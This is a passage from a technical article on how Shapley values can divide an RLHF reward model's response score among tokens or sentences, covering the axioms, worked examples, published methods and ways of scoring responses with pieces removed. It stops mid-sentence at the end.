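# Using Shapley values to split a reward model's score among the tokens and spans of a response

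## What is being divided, and how does a Shapley value divide it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's preferences. A separate reward model scores the language model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model usually gives one score to a whole response. Since 2025, researchers have tried splitting that score among the response's words, phrases or sentences, so that each piece gets its own reward. They split it using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players wins together.

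### How a language model learns from one score

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and everything written so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. In reinforcement learning, the model that writes the response is called the policy, and each choice of a token is called an action.

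*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions by imitating examples. They then collect human comparisons between responses and train the reward model on them. Finally, the policy writes new responses, the reward model rates them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy. For InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI later used for ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

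The comparisons determine what the score means. A person sees two responses to the same prompt x and chooses one. Training then adjusts the reward model r so that the formula

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r),$$

predicts the choices people made, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. A lead of one point corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. Only differences matter in this formula: adding five points to every response to a prompt would change no prediction, so a score of zero has no special meaning. And people compare complete responses. Nobody marks the sentence that won the comparison.

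A policy that chased the score without restraint could drift into text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty at each token for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, whose title abbreviates "Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards", write the standard reward at token t of a response with T tokens as

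$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \mathbb{1}[t = T]\; r(x,y).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy's probability for the token and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's. The sum of the log ratios, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The penalty applies at every token, but the reward model's score is sparse because it is added only at the last one.

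Proximal policy optimization (PPO) turns the score into an update with the help of a critic, usually another copy of the language model, which predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. In the simplest version, a token's advantage $A_t$ is the reward that actually followed minus the critic's prediction. A positive advantage pushes the token's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. PPO also limits how far each update can go. It takes the ratio $\rho_t$ of the token's new probability to its probability when the policy wrote the response, and maximises

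$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

The gradient for a token is zero if its advantage is positive and it has become more than 1+ε times as likely as before, or if its advantage is negative and it has become less than 1−ε times as likely. The critic trains alongside the policy on the same responses.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, drops the critic. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses score 2.1, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.2. The average is 1.0, so the best response scores 1.1 above it, and every token in that response receives the same positive advantage, including the filler words. The KL penalty goes directly into the training loss instead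 of the reward. Lambert gives two reasons for omitting the critic. It would take up memory, and the field has no settled way to build one.

### The credit assignment problem

Lambert points out that RLHF normally treats a whole response as a single action with a single reward, which leaves nothing to divide. But the update changes token probabilities, and a response that deserves its overall score can contain some choices that raised the score and others that lowered it. The credit assignment problem is to work out which choices had which effect.

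Cao and colleagues give an example from a task in which a small model, GPT-2, learns to write favourable film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplies the reward. Given the opening "While some scenes were", the model continues that they were "initially disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a "deeply powerful and moving story". The classifier gives the result a high score. With a sparse reward and no discounting of later rewards, the return-to-go (the sum of rewards from a given token to the end) includes the same final score at "disturbing" and at "moving", so the reward doesn't distinguish the two words, apart from any KL penalties.

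PPO's critic can separate them in principle. If its predictions were perfect, the change in predicted reward after each token would be exactly what that token was worth. But the critic has to learn those predictions from the same end-of-response scores, and Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that the quality of its estimates is still disputed. GRPO doesn't separate them, and gives every token in a response the same advantage. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter texts, so a finer reward may not be better.

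The approximation gets cruder as responses get longer. Zhang puts a typical response in early RLHF at about 500 tokens, while solutions to hard competition mathematics can pass 30,000, and agents that use tools over many turns routinely produce more than 100,000. The survey counts 56 methods from January 2024 to July 2026 that directly change how a final outcome becomes credit for individual actions. Some train extra models to evaluate intermediate steps, and others restart the policy partway through a response and observe the outcomes. Splitting the score with Shapley values requires neither, because it uses the existing reward model to score altered versions of the same text.

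### A response as a cooperative game

Cooperative game theory studies what happens when people can pool what they have. The people are called players, and any subset of them is a coalition. A characteristic function v assigns each coalition S a number v(S). Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines v(S) as the amount the coalition can be sure of winning no matter what everyone else does.

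One of Shapley's own examples is a market for gloves. Suppose two people each own a right-hand glove and a third owns a left-hand glove. A pair sells for one dollar, and a single glove is worthless. To divide the dollar, Shapley imagines the three arriving one by one in random order and gives each person the average amount their arrival adds. The amount person i adds in a given order is their marginal contribution, v(S with i) − v(S), where S is the set of people already present and v is the amount a group can earn. The owner of the left glove completes a pair unless they arrive first, so they get two thirds of a dollar. The owner of a particular right glove completes a pair only by arriving second, straight after the left glove's owner. This happens in one order out of six, so each right-glove owner gets a sixth of a dollar.

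For a game with n players, the Shapley value of player i is this average over all n! orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\, v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i) \,\big],$$

where $P_i$ is the set of players who come before i in the order. Many orders put the same people ahead of i and so produce the same marginal contribution. If S is the set ahead of i, its members can arrive in |S|! different sequences, and the players behind i in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. Grouping the orders in this way gives the other usual form of the formula, a weighted sum over subsets:

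$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \big[\, v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \,\big],$$

with N standing for the set of all players.

Cao and colleagues cut the response into consecutive pieces and treat each piece as a player. A coalition S is a set of these pieces, and v(S) is the reward model's score for the text that keeps only those pieces, in their original order. The amount to divide is v(N) − v(∅), the score of the complete response minus the score of a response with every piece removed.

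Zhang's survey defines the credit of an action as how the outcome would have differed if the model had done something else at that point and continued from there. A Shapley split instead keeps the later text as written, apart from the gaps, and measures how much the reward model's score for that finished text depends on each piece. Zhang cautions against calling such different quantities "credit" without specifying which is meant. The two can give different results because a poor first sentence may worsen everything the model writes after it, and deleting the sentence afterwards will not repair the rest.

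### Three tokens, worked through

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation with the response "I like apples", which an invented reward model scores at 2.1. The three words are the players, so there are eight coalitions. A placeholder, shown here as dots, replaces each word left out of a coalition.

| Pieces kept | Text scored | Score v(S) |
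|---|---|---|
| none | … … … | 0 |
| I | I … … | 0.3 |
| like | … like … | 0.5 |
| apples | … … apples | 1.2 |
| I, like | I like … | 0.9 |
| I, apples | I … apples | 1.3 |
| like, apples | … like apples | 1.7 |
| all | I like apples | 2.1 |

Three words have six possible orders. Adding them in the order "I", "like", "apples" raises the score from 0 to 0.3, then to 0.9, then to 2.1, so the words contribute 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. The other five rows come from the same table of scores.

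| Order of arrival | I | like | apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, like, apples | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| I, apples, like | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| like, I, apples | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| like, apples, I | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| apples, I, like | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| apples, like, I | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.317 | 0.617 | 1.167 |

Apart from rounding, the averages add up to 2.1 because each row does. Each row lists the changes in score from the empty text to the full one, so the intermediate scores cancel when the changes are added.

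The subset formula gives the same answer with fewer terms. For "I", the empty coalition has weight 1/3, the coalitions {like} and {apples} have weight 1/6 each, and {like, apples} has weight 1/3. The value is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.3) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.4) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.4) = 0.317.$$

(Readers who check this against Koo and colleagues' appendix will find 0.4 and 0.3 printed for the last two marginal contributions. Those are slips. The scores in the appendix give 0.1 and 0.4, and its final sum uses the right figures.)

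Simpler rules fail even with three words. Deleting one word at a time from the full sentence lowers the score by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, which adds up to 2.4, more than the 2.1 to be shared. Scoring each word alone gives 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2, which adds up to only 2.0. Adding the words one by one gives shares that total 2.1, but the shares depend on the order. "I" adds 0.4 to a text that already contains "like" but only 0.1 to one that contains only "apples". Averaging each word's contribution over all orders keeps the total at 2.1 without favouring any order, and Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets a short list of fairness conditions.

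Each extra player doubles the number of texts to score. A response of 20 tokens has 1,048,576 coalitions, so practical methods have to approximate. For the film review, Cao and colleagues' approximation gives +2.2 to "powerful" and +4.0 to "moving", while several tokens in the opening clause about disturbing scenes receive negative shares.

### From dividing winnings to dividing rewards

Shapley originally asked what the prospect of playing a game is worth to a player. His 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, shows that three axioms determine this value uniquely. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as a central solution concept of cooperative game theory, with applications to economic and political models.

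Statisticians and computer scientists later used Shapley values to explain predictions, treating the parts of a model's input as the players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing explanation methods, including three that already used Shapley's formula, all approximate a prediction by a baseline plus one term for each input feature. They proved that Shapley values are the only such terms with three properties they considered desirable. They named their version SHAP and proposed a quicker way to estimate the values by regression.

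A reward model also takes an input and returns a number, so the same tools apply to it. Two projects brought them into RLHF in spring 2025. In April, Koo and colleagues computed scores for individual tokens with SHAP and a related method, LIME, and used an outer search to decide how much weight to give those scores in the training reward. In May, Cao and colleagues used the estimated Shapley values directly as rewards, with no outer search, and allowed phrases and whole sentences as players to limit the number of coalitions. In most of their comparisons, both groups reported better results than with the sparse reward. Later, *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) split a reward among the candidate answers in a set instead of among the tokens of one response.

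## What do the axioms guarantee, and what do they leave open?

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, called axioms. (Shapley's 1953 list had three, because one of his axioms combined two of these.) Below, φ stands for any rule that takes a game v and returns one number for each player.

### The four axioms

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the amount there is to divide:

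$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

Splitting the reward therefore leaves its total unchanged. If a response scores 2.1 above the empty text, its shares sum to 2.1, and the split changes only where in the response the policy receives that reward. Whether the best policy stays the same depends on how the shares enter the training signal. Game theory normally assumes that v(∅) is zero, but a reward model's score for the empty text need not be zero. Cao and colleagues set v(∅) to zero, so that their shares add up to the whole score. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, instead subtracts the empty input's score from every coalition's score. If the reward model actually gives the empty text a score of c, setting v(∅) to zero adds c/n to each of the n shares.

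The symmetry axiom guarantees that interchangeable players get equal shares. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ. This condition depends on the reward model's scores, not on the meaning of the text. Two sentences with identical wording can fail it because the reward model may respond to their different positions.

Under the null player property, φᵢ = 0 if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S. A filler word therefore gets zero credit if adding it never changes a coalition's score. Few words are likely to meet this condition exactly, because a neural network's output usually shifts a little with any change to its input.

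Additivity concerns two games with the same players:

$$\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w).$$

The Shapley value also scales with the game, so the split of a·v + b·w is a times the split of v plus b times the split of w. Developers who add a helpfulness score and a safety score with fixed weights can split each score separately and combine the results with the same weights. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) draws the same conclusion for ensembles of models. The rule doesn't extend to other combinations, such as taking the lower of the two scores.

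The axioms allow negative shares. Suppose a helpful sentence scores 3 alone, a rude one scores −1 alone, and the two together score 2. The rude sentence lowers the score by 1 whether it is added first or second, so its share is −1. The helpful sentence's share is 3, more than the score of the whole response. Cao and colleagues count negative shares as an advantage of Shapley values over an earlier method that divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights, which can't be negative.

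### Why only one rule satisfies all four

The proof breaks a game into very simple ones. For a non-empty group of players T, the unanimity game $u_T$ assigns 1 to any coalition that contains all of T and 0 to any other. If this game is multiplied by a number c, players outside T never change a coalition's value, so they get nothing, and those inside T get equal shares because they are interchangeable. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to c, so the axioms allow only one split, in which each player in T gets c/|T|.

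Every game with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of such games. The multipliers come from working upwards from the smallest groups, each time subtracting what the smaller groups inside T already account for:

$$c_T = v(T) - \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subsetneq T} c_R, \qquad v = \sum_{T \neq \varnothing} c_T\, u_T.$$

By additivity, a player's share in v is the sum of its shares in the simple games:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

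Shapley's average over orders satisfies the four axioms, and it is the only rule that does.

In the "I like apples" example, the multipliers for single words are their scores alone: 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2. The pair "I, like" has 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. The pair "I, apples" has −0.2, the pair "like, apples" has 0, and all three words together have 0.2. The share of "I" is

$$0.3 + \frac{0.1}{2} - \frac{0.2}{2} + \frac{0.2}{3} = 0.317,$$

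as before. Written this way, the Shapley value looks less mysterious. It gives each player whatever it brings alone and divides every joint effect equally among the players who produce it.

The proof relies heavily on additivity, which is the hardest axiom to defend as fairness. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) quote a textbook in which Osborne and Rubinstein call additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". A good reply is Peyton Young's 1985 result that strong monotonicity can replace both additivity and the null player property. In Van Batenburg's statement of strong monotonicity, if player i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in v as in w, then φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w). The Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric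 and strongly monotonic. For a reward model, strong monotonicity means that if retraining increases what a sentence adds in every context, the sentence's share cannot fall. That seems a reasonable requirement whether or not one accepts additivity.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that the axioms determine the Shapley value for a single game, such as the one defined by a response, without being imposed on all conceivable games. It is enough to impose them on the subgames of that game and the sums and differences of those subgames. For a response, a subgame removes some pieces for good and divides the score of the rest.

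Symmetry, however, cannot be dropped. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result needs it as an extra condition, although they thought that their consistency property, a version of Young's monotonicity, already implied it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, and van Batenburg both show this with a rule that adds the players in one fixed order and credits each with the value it adds. In van Batenburg's example, two players are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, so the rule gives 1 to the first and 2 to the second. The rule has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties but is not symmetric. Crediting each sentence with the score it adds to the text before it is a rule of this kind, and it satisfies every axiom above except symmetry.

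### Guarantees lost on the way to training

The axioms hold for the exact Shapley values, but a training method that alters those values can violate them. Koo and colleagues pass their token scores through a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of those powers, and then multiply the results by the response's score. Applied to the shares 0.317, 0.617 and 1.167, this gives about 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05, which still total 2.1. But every result has the same sign as the response's score, so when that score is above zero, even tokens that contributed nothing or lowered it get a positive reward.

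In *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*, Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2026) average a segment's marginal contributions over coalitions of neighbouring segments only. This restriction does not in general preserve the core fairness guarantees, although they write that it does. Suppose three segments score 1 together and 0 in any smaller combination. By symmetry and efficiency, each should get a third. Their formula gives the middle segment zero, because the only coalition it could complete is the two outer segments, which the formula excludes because they are not adjacent. The outer segments get a third each if the average includes the empty coalition, so the shares add up to two thirds. Nath and colleagues later rescale the values to sum to one, which corrects the total but still leaves the middle segment with zero. The usual Owen value distributes the full total because it averages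 over complete orders of the players.

### When a fair share is a poor guide

Suppose two sentences make the same point, and the response scores 1 with either sentence or both, so v(1) = v(2) = v(12) = 1. Whichever sentence is added first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Leave-one-out, which credits each piece with the drop in score when it alone is removed, gives both sentences 0 because removing either one leaves the score at 1.

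Now suppose the sentences raise the score only when both are present, as when one defines a formula and the other applies it. Then v(1) = v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 1. The Shapley values are again 0.5 each, while leave-one-out gives each sentence 1, for a total of twice the actual reward.

| Relation between the sentences | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
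| Same point twice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Separate points | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Useless apart | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

An editor would cut a sentence in the first case but never in the last, yet the Shapley values are identical. Leave-one-out distinguishes the cases, but it is a bad reward for the repeated sentences because it gives no credit to a point that earned the entire score. Shapley values still reward padding, but they limit what it can gain. Three copies of the point get a third each and the total stays at 1, so the added copies only take credit from the original sentence.

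Repetition can also change how much credit other sentences get. Kumar and colleagues analyze a model with inputs A and B, then add C, an exact copy of B. To illustrate their formulas, suppose A and B are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each gets 1/2. Once C can stand in for B, A gets 2/3 and B and C get 1/6 each. (These are the shares in Shapley's glove market, where C is the spare right-hand glove.) B and C together now get less than B did before C was added, and A gets more even though A itself hasn't changed.

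With more than two players, synergy is even harder to see in the Shapley values. If a game has no value until every player is present, all players get equal shares. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. Every input gets the same share of the output, even if one is far larger than the rest.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning they carry overlapping information. The proof requires only that some equally good models disagree about which feature matters more. Two reward models that fit the same human comparisons equally well might therefore rank two overlapping sentences in opposite orders, and correct Shapley values would reproduce the disagreement.

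How much this damages training is an empirical question. Much of Kumar and colleagues' paper is about whether people understand Shapley values as explanations, a concern that doesn't apply to an optimisation algorithm. But the algorithm still uses the values, and where sentences overlap or depend on each other, the values leave out information that would help training.

### What a share doesn't predict

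Reinforcement learning searches for better responses, so it would be useful to know how the score would change if the policy wrote something else. A token's or span's share of the current score is weak evidence about that. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the input's Shapley value is 2. Although this value is positive, raising x further would lower the output, because f reaches its maximum at x = 1.

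*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this kind of example. The theorem covers any method, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the output minus a baseline and which treats additive models one feature at a time. A user sees only the attribution and must decide between two hypotheses about the model near a given input, such as whether the output rises or falls with a feature. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, the user's worst-case chances of being right under each hypothesis add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The proof constructs a model with any desired attribution and any desired behaviour near the input by adjusting what the model does further away, where the baseline lies. In experiments with neural networks on eight datasets, SHAP performed about as well as guessing on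 almost all the tasks.

The theorem assumes continuous inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A piece of text that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem doesn't cover the effects of deletion. A simpler argument shows that Shapley values computed from deletions don't determine the effects of replacement. Two reward models can give the same score to every text that deletions from a response can produce, and therefore have identical Shapley values for that response, but give very different scores when its second sentence is rewritten.

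During training, the policy generates many responses and the reward model scores them directly, so the shares aren't the only way to compare alternatives. Nath and colleagues use those scores to decide whether to reinforce a response as a whole, and use the segment values only to distribute the resulting advantage within it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and querying the model about it directly, which is reliable but takes many evaluations. In their example, detecting whether a fairly smooth model is sensitive to ten features takes roughly 20,000 evaluations for a success rate above 90%. Few training runs could run that many for every response.

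### The axioms take v as given

Sundararajan and Najmi raise the objection that matters most for splitting a reward. The uniqueness theorem determines the shares for a given v, but a machine learning model doesn't come with a v. Someone has to decide what the model outputs when an input is missing, and different decisions lead to different shares, each unique only for its own v.

One common way to define v is to average the model's output over the training examples that match the known inputs. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, a model squares the input y and ignores the input x. The case to explain is x = 5, y = 5, and no other example has either value. Learning x therefore reveals y, so x gets half the credit, 11.25 out of 22.5. This doesn't violate the null player property, because learning x changes v even though the model ignores x. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace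 missing inputs with values from a fixed baseline, which gives unused inputs zero credit. They prove a uniqueness theorem for that method, but someone must still choose the baseline.

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have made a harsher criticism since 2023. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the model's prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give zero to a relevant feature and a nonzero value to an irrelevant one, even in the same example. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) works through a small model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. In the case being explained, both inputs are 1, so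 the first input alone guarantees the output. Averaging over unknown inputs gives v(∅) = 0.75, v(1) = 1, v(2) = 1.25 and v(12) = 1. The first input adds 0.25 if it arrives first and −0.25 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 0. The second input gets 0.25, although it is irrelevant.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concluded from such cases that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed", and suggested that the formula counts coalitions it should exclude. In the critics' later work, *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the choice of characteristic function, v, and Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but change v. Their v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this change, the first input in the small example gets 1 and the second gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues also compared the new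 rankings with SHAP's on real data, using a scale where 1 means that the top features match perfectly. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers to zero on images of handwritten digits.

However, their v would be awkward to use as a reward. Fixing more features can only help guarantee a prediction, so no share can be negative, even for a harmful sentence. A function that suits one purpose can be wrong for another, and the axioms don't help us choose.

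The axioms determine every share once v is fixed, but they don't restrict the choice of v, so they allow any split of a response's score. If v(S) is defined as the sum of the shares that a given split assigns to the pieces in S, each piece adds exactly its own share to every coalition. The Shapley values then reproduce that split, and all four axioms hold. Even the ordinary sparse reward, with the whole score on the last token, is the Shapley split of some game. The shares' connection to quality comes from choosing to compute v(S) by running the reward model on actual text, with something, such as Cao and colleagues' empty spaces, in place of the missing pieces.

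## How is a response with pieces missing scored?

The Shapley formula uses a score for every coalition, or subset, of the response's pieces, but the policy wrote only the full response. A response of ten sentences has 1,024 coalitions, so an exact calculation needs scores for 1,023 texts with at least one sentence missing. The full response's score has a weight of only one tenth in each sentence's share. The rest of the share depends on how the reward model scores incomplete texts and on what, if anything, replaces the missing sentences.

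### Four ways to fill a gap

The simplest method is to leave out the missing pieces and join the rest, as Nath and colleagues do. In their main task, the policy turns a shopper's vague request into a search query, and the reward measures how well a search system ranks the right products. The players are phrases in the query. In their illustration, adding "coats" to two earlier phrases raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.72. Deletion suits this task because the search system can still run a query with a phrase missing.

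Cao and colleagues' formula for v(S) also joins the remaining pieces, but their implementation leaves each remaining piece in its place and fills the other positions with empty spaces.

In their worked example, Koo and colleagues use a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. Models such as BERT encounter this symbol in training, because they learn by predicting the words it hides. The Llama-type models that Koo and colleagues use as reward models learn by predicting the next token and normally have no mask token. For such models, the text-masking tool in the SHAP software package inserts three dots unless the user chooses something else. It can also replace a run of missing tokens with a single mask, which hides how much text is missing.

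The fourth method is to let the policy write something new in the gaps. Cao and colleagues describe this as the ideal. It keeps the pieces in S fixed, samples the others from the current policy many times, and averages the scores:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, y_S)}\big[\, r(x, y') \,\big],$$

where $y_S$ is the set of kept pieces and y′ is a complete response that contains them. Every text that the reward model scores is then a finished response. But Cao and colleagues use blanks instead, as a practical approximation. A language model writes from left to right, so it can't easily fill a gap in the middle with words that suit what comes afterwards. That takes a model trained for the purpose, or many attempts of which most go to waste. Averaging also multiplies the work. With eight samples per coalition, the ten-sentence response needs more than 8,000 new texts.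 SHAP's masking tool produces one altered text per coalition and does no averaging.

Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* mentions replacing each missing token with a sampled one, which is similar to this method but takes less compute. If the sampling ignores the surrounding words, the resulting text can be nonsense.

### One answer, four sets of shares

Suppose someone asks whether they can eat a certain wild mushroom raw, and the policy correctly answers "Not safe". The two words are the players, and the complete answer scores 2. The other scores in this example are invented but plausible for each kind of gap.

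Deleting "Not" leaves "safe", a fluent answer that could lead to someone being poisoned, so it scores −2. Replacing "Not" with a blank still leaves an answer that reads as "safe", and the reward model takes off another half point for the odd spacing, as it does for every text with a blank. Replacing "Not" with a mask shows that a word is missing, so the answer is ambiguous and scores 0.

As an example of resampling, suppose the policy answers "Not safe" 60% of the time, "Not advisable" 20% of the time and "Perfectly safe" 20% of the time, and the reward model gives these answers scores of 2, 2 and −2. If "safe" stays fixed and the first word is resampled, that word is "Not" in three cases out of four, so the average score is 1.

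| What fills the gap | Text without "Not" | v(∅) | v(Not) | v(safe) | Share of "Not" | Share of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | safe | −1 | 0 | −2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| A blank | (blank) safe | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| A mask | ▢ safe | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The policy's own words | Not safe, or Perfectly safe | 1.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The response and its score are the same in every row, and all four axioms hold in each. But "Not" gets five times as much credit as "safe" under deletion, while the two words get equal credit under masking. Under resampling, "safe" gets slightly negative credit because holding that word fixed makes the dangerous answer a little more likely.

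In the resampling row, unlike the others, v(∅) is the policy's average score on this prompt, so the shares add up to 0.8, the amount by which this answer beat the average. GRPO estimates this difference from a group of responses, then divides it by the standard deviation of their scores. Resampling would therefore split something close to an advantage, which is what training needs.

Having the policy fill in the missing pieces has drawbacks besides the computation it requires. If the policy always wrote "Not" before "safe", it would put the word back whenever the calculation removed it, so removing "Not" from the complete answer would leave the score unchanged. That is reasonable for training, since a choice the policy always makes needs no reinforcement, but it is a strange way to explain why the answer was good. The shares would also change whenever the policy did, even if the response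 and reward model stayed the same.

### Reward models and broken text

People compare only complete responses, so training doesn't directly make a reward model's scores for fragments sensible. Cao and colleagues trained a reward model for their summarisation task that agreed with about 74% of human choices in held-out comparisons. They give no such figure for summaries with pieces missing, and it isn't obvious how to get one, because nobody has asked people which of two such summaries they prefer.

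Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method assumes the reward model can meaningfully score partial text. They add that this assumption may fail for rule-based rewards that check only a final answer, as in mathematics. Suppose a checker gives 1 to any text that contains the right answer and 0 to any other. Removing the reasoning then never changes the score, so the answer gets a share of 1 and each step of reasoning gets 0. If the answer comes last, the method reproduces the original sparse reward after considerable extra computation.

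Nath and colleagues make the objection more strongly. They write that standard preference reward models cannot score partial completions, and they offer their search task as a better setting because search systems naturally accept fragments. In their main text, they support the claim about reward models with a citation, not an experiment. The objection also applies to their own second task, in which the policy summarises a customer's tastes from past purchases, the players are sentences, and the reward comes from a model trained on preference comparisons in the usual way.

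Even for search, the evidence that fragment scores give good credit is modest. Nath and colleagues found a correlation of 0.289 between each phrase's credit and how well the phrase retrieved products on its own, compared with 0.078 for credit based on attention weights. But this test compares one score based on fragments with another, so it can't show that either predicts what would have happened if the policy had written a different query.

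Shuyuan Zhang, one of SCAR's authors, is too optimistic on this point in a later document, *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025). (A different Zhang wrote the survey of credit assignment.) Zhang criticises earlier methods for scoring partial text that lies outside the reward model's training distribution, and presents SCAR as the solution. SCAR waits until the response is complete before it assigns credit, but the calculation still scores texts full of blanks, as Zhang explains a few pages later. The document's list of limitations also repeats the assumption about partial text.

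This problem came up earlier in research on explaining text classifiers. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argued in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability* that when a method removes words from an input, the model's random starting weights can influence which words appear important, because training has not settled how the model should treat such inputs. They also compared five ways of removing words and found that some produce more unfamiliar inputs than others. Their remedy was to include texts with missing words in the training data. These texts can keep their original labels when used to train a classifier, but there is no equally good label for a reward model, because a response that people preferred when it was whole may deserve to lose once its best sentence is removed.

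Some of the error that gaps introduce into the shares is easy to predict. Suppose the reward model takes p points off any text with a gap of any size. The penalty disappears only when the last missing piece is added. Each of the n pieces is added last in 1/n of the orders, so every share rises by p/n. This is why both shares in the blank row of the mushroom example are 0.25 higher than under deletion. If the reward model instead takes off k points for each missing piece, adding any piece removes one penalty, so every share rises by k.

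Raising every piece's score by the same amount does not change their ranking, but it can still affect training. It does not change the output of Koo and colleagues' softmax, but it does change the result of Nath and colleagues' rescaling, which divides each score by the total. Under that rescaling, scores of 1 and 3 give two pieces 25% and 75% of the credit. Adding 4 to each score makes the split more even, at 42% and 58%.

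Uneven penalties are worse. Removing a verb usually breaks a sentence, but removing an adjective often doesn't. If the reward model penalises broken grammar, the verb will therefore get extra credit, even if any competent policy would have put a verb there. Larger pieces reduce this problem, and so does Nath and colleagues' rule of keeping only neighbouring pieces together, which they justify partly by arguing that scattered fragments could distort the reward.

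How much this matters depends on the reward model. Cao and colleagues' film-review task is an easy case because "deeply moving" still sounds favourable when the rest of the review is blank. Blanking is a bigger problem for a model that scores the helpfulness of instructions, because step four may no longer make sense without step three. A useful check would be to compute v(S) by resampling for some coalitions in a few hundred responses, then compare the results with the scores of the blanked versions. Cao and colleagues call resampling the ideal but don't report such a comparison. Without one, we can't tell how much blanking distorts the scores.

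### The score of an empty response

On paper, Cao and colleagues' shares add up to r(x, y) because they set v(∅) to zero. A reward model, however, gives some score even to a response made entirely of blanks. Call this score b(x, n), where n is now the number of blanks. If the calculation uses the actual score of the blank text, efficiency gives

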